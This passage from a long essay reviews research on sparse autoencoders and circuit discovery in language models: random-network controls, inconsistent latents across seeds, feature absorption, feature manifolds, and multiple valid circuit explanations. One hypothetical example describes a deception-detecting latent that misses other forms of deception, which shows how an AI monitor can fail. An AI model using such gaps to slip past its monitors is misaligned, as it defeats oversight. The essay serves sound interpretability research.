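The output contains the same features, z, but their directions are now the columns of WD. An autoencoder that finds them has correctly described the random network's activations. On this view, the problem is with the score or what people infer from it, not with the latents.

I expect this explains the many latents for single words, but it can't explain everything Heap and colleagues found. They also passed structureless noise through small random networks, and the outputs were almost as easy to describe sparsely as when the inputs had real sparse structure. Random layers may therefore create some of the sparsity that autoencoders exploit. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

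If a random network can pass a regularity in the text through to a well-labelled latent, so can a trained one. A latent for the word "file" in a trained model might reflect only the presence of that word in the input. The reply therefore supports the latent as a true description of the activations, but it also implies that a high score is not evidence that the model learned anything.

The results for chess are more encouraging. Heap and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from transformers with random weights. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare in the way many words are. If so, the input supplies less sparse structure, and what the autoencoders find depends more on what the network has learned.

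### Are the abstract features missing?

A better defence is that the trained and random networks have different kinds of latents, even if their average scores are similar. To test this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different words. If a share pₜ of its activity falls on word t, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

A latent that responds only to "file" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

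This is good evidence that training adds something that the automated scores miss. But entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, because a latent that responds to a meaningless jumble of words also has high entropy. Latents in the control with random embeddings had consistently high entropy, yet they could hardly have been abstract, since nobody could label them better than chance. Entropy is informative only when the latent also has a label that works. Even then, it shows only that the latent responds to a range of words, which might have little in common beyond often appearing in the same sort of document.

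Heap and colleagues' evidence suggests that only some autoencoder latents reflect learning. They don't claim that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models. An average over a hundred latents can't establish which ones reflect learning, so a researcher has to test a particular latent before making a claim about it.

### Randomising the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues turned the control around. They kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder, to find out how much the usual tests depend on the directions and activation patterns that the autoencoder learns. They used three baselines:

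- Frozen decoder: each latent's direction stays at its random starting value, while the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine what activates each latent stay random, and training adjusts only the threshold and the decoder.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

Most of the tests used Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. For probing, the researchers looked for the single latent that best identified a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measured its accuracy. For causal editing, they replaced some of the latents' values for one subject with those for another. A good edit would change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer about which language Parisians speak as French. The editing score averages how well the edit changed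 the intended fact and how well it left other facts unchanged.

The results for BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma's twelfth layer, averaged over three training runs, were:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

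The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders, and that passing the standard tests is therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

The conclusion is right, but "match" is too strong. The paper's headline comparison uses the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across models, layers and designs. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

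The soft-frozen decoder, which comes closest overall, is also much less random than it sounds. A similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees. Write the starting direction as r and any perpendicular direction as u. Training can then move the latent to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

which has a similarity of 0.6 with u. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a latent has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of an arbitrary true feature, and that is correct, but a similarity of 0.6 is already a lot of learning. When they allowed less movement, requiring a similarity of 0.95, editing fell only slightly, to 0.68. But even this limit allows a similarity of 0.31 with a new direction.

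The two fully frozen baselines are better controls, and they do worse. Their raw editing scores overstate their performance, because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, with zero for altering the intended fact and full marks for preserving the others. Another result in the paper supports this reading. One frozen autoencoder, trained on Llama-3-8B, explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet it scored 0.49 on editing, against 0.53 for the fully trained version. If 0.5 is the starting point, the frozen decoder in the table gained about 0.05 on editing and the trained autoencoder about 0.22. This comparison gives some support to learned directions on Gemma, though on Llama even the trained autoencoder hardly improved on doing nothing.

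In probing, however, the frozen decoder closes most of the gap between chance (0.5) and the trained score, and the frozen encoder closes more than half. With 73,728 latents, some will track almost any common concept by luck, so a single latent that correlates with a concept is very weak evidence that the model has a matching feature.

Some latents in the partly random autoencoders looked abstract, including one for expressions about future events and deadlines. This is consistent with the finding that random networks lack abstract latents, because here the language model was fully trained. Together, the results suggest that abstract latents depend on what the model has learned, but that fairly arbitrary directions can pick up some of it. So an abstract latent is evidence that the model's activations contain the information, but much weaker evidence that the model uses that particular direction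 as a unit.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and random autoencoders on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Some trained latents responded to clearer visual concepts, but in two of the four layers many remained ambiguous. They did not test transcoders, which researchers use to trace circuits, but noted that the same controls would apply. They describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and their results best support that modest description.

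### Fifty variables and a giraffe

A more fundamental objection would remain even if autoencoders passed all of these controls. It comes from a thought experiment, which interpretability researchers have discussed online, about a model that draws whatever animal the user asks for. The model's first thirty layers convert the request into fifty numbers that describe traits such as size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the animal using only these numbers. They draw a giraffe when the numbers take certain values, but they contain no separate representation of a giraffe.

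A large autoencoder trained on the later layers, using requests for many different animals, may well return latents for "giraffe" and "elephant". With even more latents, it might add one for "fat giraffe".

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose that the fifty variables lie along perpendicular directions and that a giraffe has a value of 1 on each. An autoencoder with one latent for each variable can rebuild the giraffe's activation perfectly, with a total activity of 50. But a single latent pointing in the direction of that activation can also rebuild it, with an activity of √50, or about 7, so the penalty is about seven times smaller. A TopK autoencoder would be just as misleading, because with k set to 32, as in most of the experiments by Heap and colleagues, it couldn't show fifty active variables at once even if the model used exactly those.

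The giraffe latent would fire on requests for giraffes, get an excellent automated score and be absent from a random network. But it would describe the animals in the data better than it described how the model draws them.

A forum post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…*, raises the same worry about language models. Suppose developers train a model on text that excludes Wikipedia, and someone then trains an autoencoder on the model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia. The autoencoder may produce a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, even though the model had no reason to learn such a feature. The post is concerned with latents that exist only because something is common in the autoencoder's data, rather than with features the autoencoder misses because the relevant text was absent.

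This could matter in practice. In another of the post's examples, an autoencoder trained on a model's activations during strategy games finds a latent that seems to represent strategic deception. The model uses a broader feature, something like power dynamics, and the deceptive moves in those games happened to cluster together. A developer who monitored the latent for signs of deception would miss other kinds of deception.

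Both examples are hypothetical, and there is a good reply to the one about giraffes. A language model does a huge number of different things, but only a few of them at a time. Variables for drawing animals would be inactive while it translated Latin or wrote code, so even variables that are all active together on one task would be sparse overall. An autoencoder also has a limited number of latents for all these tasks. Representing the variables would take fifty latents instead of the thousand needed for individual animals, so the autoencoder might learn the variables after all.

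That makes the problem less likely in a language model than in the animal-drawing model, but only if latents are scarce. A larger dictionary has room for more specific combinations, and the penalty still favors them. Nobody knows in advance which dictionary size would recover the variables, or whether any would.

### What interventions can add

An autoencoder is trained only on activations, so its training contains no information about what the model does with them afterwards. Bricken and colleagues base their main defence on this, arguing that if changing a latent has effects that fit its label, the match must come from the model.

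Towards Monosemanticity describes a latent that responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the text on which the latent is active, and 98% when it is strongly active. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Fixing the latent at a high value made the model generate text that matched the latent's label, even though the prompt was only a list of numbers. This latent was chosen partly because it was easy to analyse, but the paper also reports a test on a wider sample. Given only a latent's label, a language model guessed which words the latent made more likely with 74% accuracy, compared with 58% for ordinary neurons and 50% by chance.

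These results are the best evidence in the paper that the latents are more than regularities in the text. They come from a one-layer model, in which a latent affects the output almost directly. In a deeper model, many steps lie between a latent and the output, so it is harder to know what effect to expect.

The giraffe latent would also pass this kind of test, because turning it up would move all fifty variables towards their giraffe settings and the model would draw a giraffe. So an intervention can show that a direction affects the output, and that its label fits the effect, without showing that the model uses the direction as a unit. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

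To tell the two accounts apart, a researcher needs an intervention for which they predict different results. The forum post proposes giving someone five real latents and five invented ones with similar properties, and asking them to identify the real ones from the model's weights and at most one prompt, without access to the dataset. This would be easy in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, because the weights visibly line up with the features. Success on a language model would be evidence that the model treats the real latents' directions differently from others.

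Researchers can also test the difference with unusual combinations of variables. In the animal-drawing model, a researcher who knew the fifty variables could set them to a combination of values that no animal in the data has, and get a drawing of a unicorn. Someone who described the model only by its latents for giraffes, elephants and other familiar animals would have no reason to expect that to work.

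## Is there one correct set of features?

If a network is made up of particular features, then analysing it twice should produce the same list. Researchers can check this by training sparse autoencoders with different seeds, the numbers that determine their random starting weights. The model under study and its input text stay the same, so any difference in the latents comes from the autoencoders' training.

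### The same data, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents each on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. The latents have no fixed order, so an algorithm paired each one with a partner in the other autoencoder, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their latents. Two autoencoders with 131,000 latents each, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

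The share of unmatched latents fell only slowly with more runs. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 at predicting when it was active. So a single run misses features that another would report, and a convincing label is weak evidence that another run would find the same latent.

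Overlap increased with longer training, but it fell when the autoencoders had more latents or used more of them at once. The drop with more latents counts against the hope that bigger dictionaries will converge on one true list of features. ReLU autoencoders with a penalty on activity agreed with one another more than TopK autoencoders did. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used the ReLU design and smaller dictionaries, had found that over 90% of latents recurred.

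### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units don't break down into smaller ones). They tested completeness by "stitching" two autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2, adding latents from one with 1,536 latents to one with 768. If adding a latent improved the reconstruction, that latent carried information the smaller autoencoder lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the stitched autoencoder was representing something twice, and the researchers could instead replace the old counterparts with the new latent.

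For example, the larger dictionary had a latent for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest directions in the smaller one had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Of the larger dictionary's 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues found more such additions at each increase in size, up to 12,288 latents, so the smaller dictionaries were all incomplete.

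A very large dictionary is the obvious remedy, but its latents may not be atomic. Suppose that a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", can do it with only one active. The preference for sparsity therefore favours the nine combinations over the six separate colours and shapes, much as it favoured a giraffe latent over the fifty variables for drawing animals.

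To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE split the latent for Albert Einstein into components for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. They also gave a language model the labels of a latent's components and asked it to pick that latent's label from five options. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

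These decompositions are good evidence that latents in large dictionaries share components, but weaker evidence that those components are the real units. With about four components per latent, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and the other 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The meta-SAE is also designed to produce sparse sums, and the researchers again chose its size, 2,304 components. Leask and colleagues don't claim that their components are canonical. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

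### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a bigger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. For example, Bricken and colleagues found three base64 latents in place of one, which respond to letters, digits and encoded ASCII text respectively. Splitting is fairly harmless, because anyone who finds all the narrower latents can recombine them.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined a latent in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It did not activate on "short", but a latent specific to that word did, and the second latent's direction included a component of the "starts with S" direction. Removing the second latent's contribution made the model much less likely to name S as the first letter of "short". When the researchers took out the S component first, removing the rest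 made almost no difference, so the latent for "short" had absorbed the broader feature.

Training encourages this for the same reason that it favours a latent for "blue square". One latent that combines "starts with S" and "short" needs less total activity than two separate ones. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with four invented features. An autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another.

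Ordinary text gives the autoencoder no examples of the word "short" without its initial S. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate the general point with sentiment and topic in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that testing whether the two vary independently requires cases in which one changes and the other stays the same.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. This is a serious problem for anyone using a latent as an alarm, because it might fail to activate on cases that have latents of their own. Absorption isn't evidence against the existence of features, though, since it also occurred in the invented data, which was built to contain them. In Gemma, simple classifiers trained on the activations recognised first letters better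 than any autoencoder's latents did, so the information was available in a more regular form than the latents suggested.

### Features on curves and surfaces

The examples so far treat features as separate directions, but some properties vary continuously. For instance, language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a loop, with Sunday next to Monday. Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold.

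The simplest case is a circle of radius 1. Suppose that an autoencoder covers it with k equally spaced latents and may use only one at a time. A point at an angle φ from the nearest latent has a component of cos φ along that latent, so the autoencoder misses sin²φ of its squared length. The worst points lie halfway between two latents, at an angle of π/k, where the missing share is

sin²(π/k).

If two neighbouring latents can be active together, they can rebuild every point exactly. The total activity this takes is greatest at the same halfway points, where it is 1/cos(π/k).

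| Latents | Worst-case share missed with one active | Worst-case activity with two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 1.41 |
| 8 | 15% | 1.08 |
| 16 | 4% | 1.02 |

More latents give a better fit or a lower penalty, but no individual latent is the unit. Rotating all sixteen by five degrees would work exactly as well, and the circle stays the same under every rotation.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders on such a circle and found that they spread their latents around it. Adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens. A common curve could therefore use up latents that could have represented rarer features. In one simulation with a single feature of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million features. But when the points also varied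 in distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped reducing the loss and the autoencoders did not tile the shape. Michaud and colleagues could not establish which case real models resemble.

### What groups of latents recover

Researchers at the company Goodfire looked for such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an autoencoder can represent a curve. In compact capture, a few latents serve as coordinates for the whole curve. In shattering, each stretch of the curve has its own latent. In dilution, which lies between the two, many partly redundant latents cover overlapping stretches.

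In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, all five sparse autoencoder designs trained on Llama tended towards dilution. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a curve well after they outnumbered the dimensions the curve occupies. Some latents for calendar years were active for years with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade. For temperature, one latent was labelled as cold weather and its effects, and another as extreme heat. Both labels may be accurate, but a reader could not tell from either that the model has a temperature scale running from cold to hot.

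Together, the latents reveal more. Bhalla and colleagues picked the three latents most relevant to the days of the week and projected the model's activations onto the space they span. The loop of days reappeared, and the same procedure recovered the arrangement of colours. That required knowing in advance which concept to look for, so they also tried to find groups of latents automatically. They recorded each latent's state as s = 1 when active and s = −1 when not, and fitted a model in which the probability of a whole pattern of activity is proportional to

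exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

Here hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents i and j attract or exclude each other after accounting for everything else. Strong links of either sign suggest that two latents belong to the same structure, because latents for neighbouring stretches may be active together while latents for distant stretches exclude each other. Grouping latents by these links recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political leaning, as well as one that nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Grouping them by the similarity of their directions worked poorly.

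Bhalla and colleagues regard this as a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing, which makes the groups less distinct. Their evidence that Llama uses the curves is also incomplete. When they moved the activations gradually from the centre for "Wednesday" to the centre for "Thursday", the output probabilities changed smoothly. This shows that the region affects the output, but almost any gradual path between the two days would produce a gradual change.

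### Counting characters in a line

Anthropic's study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to showing that a model uses a curve as a whole. Much of the training text for language models has lines of limited width, so predicting it well requires detecting when a line is full. Using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, the researchers found ten latents that track the number of characters since the last line break. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises.

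The team then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variance. The ten latents approximated the whole curve, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

Deleting the six-dimensional subspace substantially damaged the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activations in the subspace with the average for a different count changed whether the model started a new line. The researchers also found attention heads that rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, at a fixed offset, with a similar curve for the line's width. The match is strongest when the line is nearly full. This operation works on the whole curve, so it is better evidence than the shape alone that the curve is a unit.

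Gurnee and colleagues agree that every step can also be written as interactions between latents, but they consider that description needlessly complicated and call the extra complexity a "complexity tax". They still needed the latents to find the curve. They had first tried probes and patching alone, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities.

Dictionaries of different sizes contained very similar latents for this task, contrary to what the circle would suggest. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line provides a natural anchor. A circle has no starting point, so nothing fixes where its latents should go. Some splitting still occurred, as three latents covered roughly 20 to 45 characters but responded differently to line width. T-Tech's follow-up on open models, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, also reports latents that are most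 active at particular positions, and finds that automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

This case was unusually favourable because a researcher can calculate the correct count for any text. Drawing the equivalent curve would be much harder for a concept that nobody knows how to measure.

### Subspaces that recur

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curves also explain why different seeds give different latents, since there are many equally good ways to tile the same shape. This explanation is incomplete, because different tilings of the circle can still match. If two seeds each place four equally spaced latents around it, every latent in one set lies within 45 degrees of a latent in the other. The cosine of 45 degrees is 0.707, so even the worst rotation would pass the 0.7 threshold on decoder directions. Failed matches require some other difference, such as uneven tiling or a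 structure spread over many more dimensions.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked for structure of that kind. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed, and measured how often each latent's direction reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of the latents were stable, reappearing at least 95% of the time, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing at most 5% of the time. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies used different models and layers, and Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder weights to match.

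Removing stable latents did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing unstable ones. This was true even though the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often. Unstable latents also tended to have superficial labels, such as words starting with "Div", whereas one stable latent responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic labels could still score highly. Stability is therefore a useful check even on latents with good labels.

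A latent can be stable across runs without being a real part of the network, because all the runs share the same assumptions. ReLU autoencoders with about as many active latents as TopK ones were far more consistent, with 81% of latents stable, but they explained 83% of the variance compared with 89% for TopK. More training didn't remove the disagreement between runs, and the unstable share levelled off at around 8%.

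The space spanned by the unstable latents recurred across runs, even though the individual latents didn't. The main directions of that space in one run approximated the unstable latents in other runs well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run worked almost as well on another. An experiment with synthetic data shows how this could happen. Gerasimov and colleagues generated activations from 100 features in 32 dimensions and put 20 of them in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The latents for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane they spanned was fairly consistent across runs.

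In GPT-2, however, the recurring space is far larger than a plane. By the team's measure, it occupies 59–65% of the model's 768 dimensions, roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. A random subspace of 500 dimensions would, on average, capture 65% of the squared length of an arbitrary direction. The space does recur, but finding it narrows down what the model represents far less than finding the six-dimensional space for counting characters does. Gerasimov and colleagues present shared subspaces as one mechanism behind the disagreement and don't claim that these subspaces account for every unstable latent.

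The team also pooled latents from several autoencoders trained with different seeds, removed near-duplicates and kept the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, an autoencoder built from these latents explained about as much variance as an ordinary one, so at least some of the dependence on the seed is avoidable.

### No units, other units or several levels

Paulo and Belrose conclude that latents are a useful way of dividing up the activations, not an exhaustive list of the features a model "truly" uses. That is a fair conclusion about the autoencoders they tested, but it doesn't show that the model has no true features. Gerasimov and colleagues put 20 definite features in a plane, and their autoencoders still disagreed about them. We would expect runs to disagree if there were no true features, but also if there were features that autoencoders cannot isolate.

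Perhaps the units exist but have another shape, such as a curve, rather than being single directions. This is convincing for counting characters, because later parts of the model operate on the whole curve. It is less convincing as a general theory, because about half of the GPT-2 latents recurred as single directions and carried most of the useful information. But a latent can recur without being a unit, since the latents for counting characters recur across dictionaries of different sizes and are still pieces of a curve.

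A third possibility is that several levels of description are correct. Hu and colleagues cite the recurring subspaces as a sign that an explanation may hold at one level while the details below it change. They accept that different levels may each capture part of a mechanism. The study of line breaks supports this best, because the researchers could translate between the latents and the curve. The two descriptions differ mainly in length, and Dennett's account of real patterns allows that kind of difference.

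Even if several levels of description are allowed, not every description is acceptable. Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence supports a class of explanations equally well, and that researchers should claim only what all of them have in common. For the circle, that class includes every rotation of the latents, so a researcher can attribute the circle to the model but not the position of any one latent. For the Einstein latent, nobody yet knows what the class includes, because the evidence comes from reconstruction and labels. That evidence does not show whether later layers respond to the Einstein direction as a whole, to its components or to both.

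## Do circuits show how the model computes?

Researchers look for circuits to explain how a network gets from "Dallas" to "Austin", which a list of features would not explain even if it were correct. Their usual evidence for a circuit is that it gives the same answers as the whole network on some task. The more circuits that would pass this test, the less a pass reveals about how the network itself computes the answers.

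### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers begin with a narrow task that has a clear answer. In a popular one, called indirect object identification, the model completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a drink to", where the answer is "Anna". The researchers pair each prompt with an almost identical one that has a different answer, for instance by changing the second "Ben" to "Anna".

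They also draw the model as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, which are the layers of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention. An edge connects two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of activation patching on such a pair. If copying a node's activation from the partner's run into the original run spoils the answer, the node is necessary for that answer. If copying the activation from the original run into the partner's run restores the answer, the node is enough to carry the relevant information.

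An algorithm called ACDC tests each edge in this way and removes those with the smallest effects. Testing them separately is slow in a large model, so a faster method, EAP-IG, estimates all the effects together. For each edge, it multiplies the difference between the two activations by the output's average sensitivity to that activation. The remaining edges form the circuit. Researchers then neutralise everything else and check how often the circuit still gives the right answer.

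That last check is often lenient. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of every node in the circuit, including connections the search had rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### Two circuits for one function

The function XOR takes two inputs, a and b, and answers yes if exactly one of them is on. One way to compute it is "a or b, and not both". Another is "a and not b, or b and not a". A single small network can contain both. Suppose that it has four neurons:

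p = ReLU(a + b)
q = ReLU(a + b − 1)
r = ReLU(a − b)
s = ReLU(b − a)

Its output is y = ½(p − 2q) + ½(r + s), and a value above ¼ counts as yes. Neurons p and q carry out the "not both" method, since p is positive if either input is on and q is positive only if both are. Neurons r and s carry out the other method.

| a | b | p − 2q | r + s | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
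| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ |

If a researcher deletes r and s, y is 0 or ½ in the first four rows and every answer stays correct. Deleting p and q instead has the same result. A search that tries to remove neurons one at a time, starting with p, ends up with r and s as the circuit. If it starts with r, it ends up with p and q. Either circuit gives the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs, so a researcher who found only one of them would be wrong to call it the network's method.

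The two methods are not equivalent in general. In the last row, where both inputs are one half, p − 2q is 1 and r + s is 0. Testing unusual inputs can therefore distinguish between explanations that give the same results on ordinary inputs.

### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of ambiguity in trained networks. They trained a network to compute XOR. It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

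They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron. The gates had to fit the neurons' activations and one another. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average. In the four-neuron network above, for example, neuron p has two. Its value is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on, and 2 when both are on. It can be read as OR if 1 and 2 both count as on, or as AND if only 2 does. Both readings are consistent with the output because r and s supply the answer either way.

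The team also tried the reverse, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each might run. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

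These counts are alarming, but matching the behaviour of a yes-or-no function of two inputs is a weak requirement, because the function has only four cases. A circuit with one unnecessary connection also counts as a separate circuit if its answers remain correct. When the team trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though there was no clear further drop beyond four functions. A language model has to do far more than four things, which might rule out many explanations, but it also has far more parts from which to build them. Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models to show why it would.

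In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit did not settle which explanation was true. They also question whether size should decide this, since an explanation with one more node than its rival may still be the true one.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a stricter standard than matching outputs. It requires an algorithm's intermediate steps to correspond to states of the network, so that changing a step has the same effect as changing the corresponding state.

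Suppose a network must answer yes if two pairs of shapes both match or both don't, and no otherwise. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Given two circles followed by a star and a moon, it answers no. A researcher can replace the algorithm's result for the first pair with the result from another input, whose first pair doesn't match. Both pairs now count as mismatched, so the algorithm answers yes. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

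A trained network rarely uses separate neurons for each step of a computation, so researchers first apply an alignment map, which re-expresses the activations in new coordinates. They usually allow only rotations and similar linear maps.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a limit, for any network that performs a task and any algorithm for that task, some map aligns the two perfectly. Causal abstraction would then provide almost no evidence about which algorithm the network uses. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that every output can still be reached from every layer, and that the network is big enough to hold the algorithm's steps.

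The result depends largely on the assumption that every input produces a different activation vector. If so, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from that vector and calculate whatever the algorithm would have calculated. After the swap, the map's inverse can produce an activation that makes the remaining layers give the required answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performed.

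Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. Using a flexible neural network as the map, they aligned an algorithm for indirect object identification with Pythia language models. The alignment was nearly perfect for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. When the map was linear, its accuracy on the 410-million-parameter model roughly followed the model's own accuracy as the model learned the task.

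However, the flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in the maps' training data. On a version of the task with pairs of shapes, one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50% with every map the team tried, probably because even the flexible map wasn't powerful enough. So although a map that fits any algorithm to any network exists in principle, researchers can find one only in some cases.

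Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and are willing to say that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense. But they argue that some of these claims explain nothing. A good explanation predicts success on new cases. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes by the algorithm above and can tell up from down, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. A map supports such predictions only if it picks out states that the network uses on new inputs, so Geiger and colleagues want to restrict which maps are allowed. They cite evidence that steps located with linear maps help predict how well a model will perform on altered versions of a task. They leave open which restriction is right, and it may differ between kinds of system.

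This is a good answer to the claim that causal abstraction is empty, and the failure on new names supports that answer. But restricting the maps doesn't make the explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues found 159 matches in their XOR network even though they assigned only whole neurons to each step and used no rotations.

### Different circuits, one computation

Finding several circuits doesn't necessarily mean there are several mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to produce D. They divided words into four bands by how common they were in the training text, and added a control condition with a mixture of words. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

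The circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rare words were larger, but edges found only for one band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges that most bands shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits that worked equally well. Someone who compared only the diagrams might conclude that the models copy rare words by a special method. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this misleading appearance "phantom specialization".

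They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Ablations had already confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests detected this difference in all six models.

This makes non-uniqueness look less serious. A search may return different incomplete diagrams of one mechanism, and the parts they share may describe it fairly well. But the nodes in this study were whole attention heads and MLP blocks. If p, q, r and s all sat in the same MLP block, the diagram would show them as one node and would look the same for both ways of computing XOR.

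### Consistency and specificity

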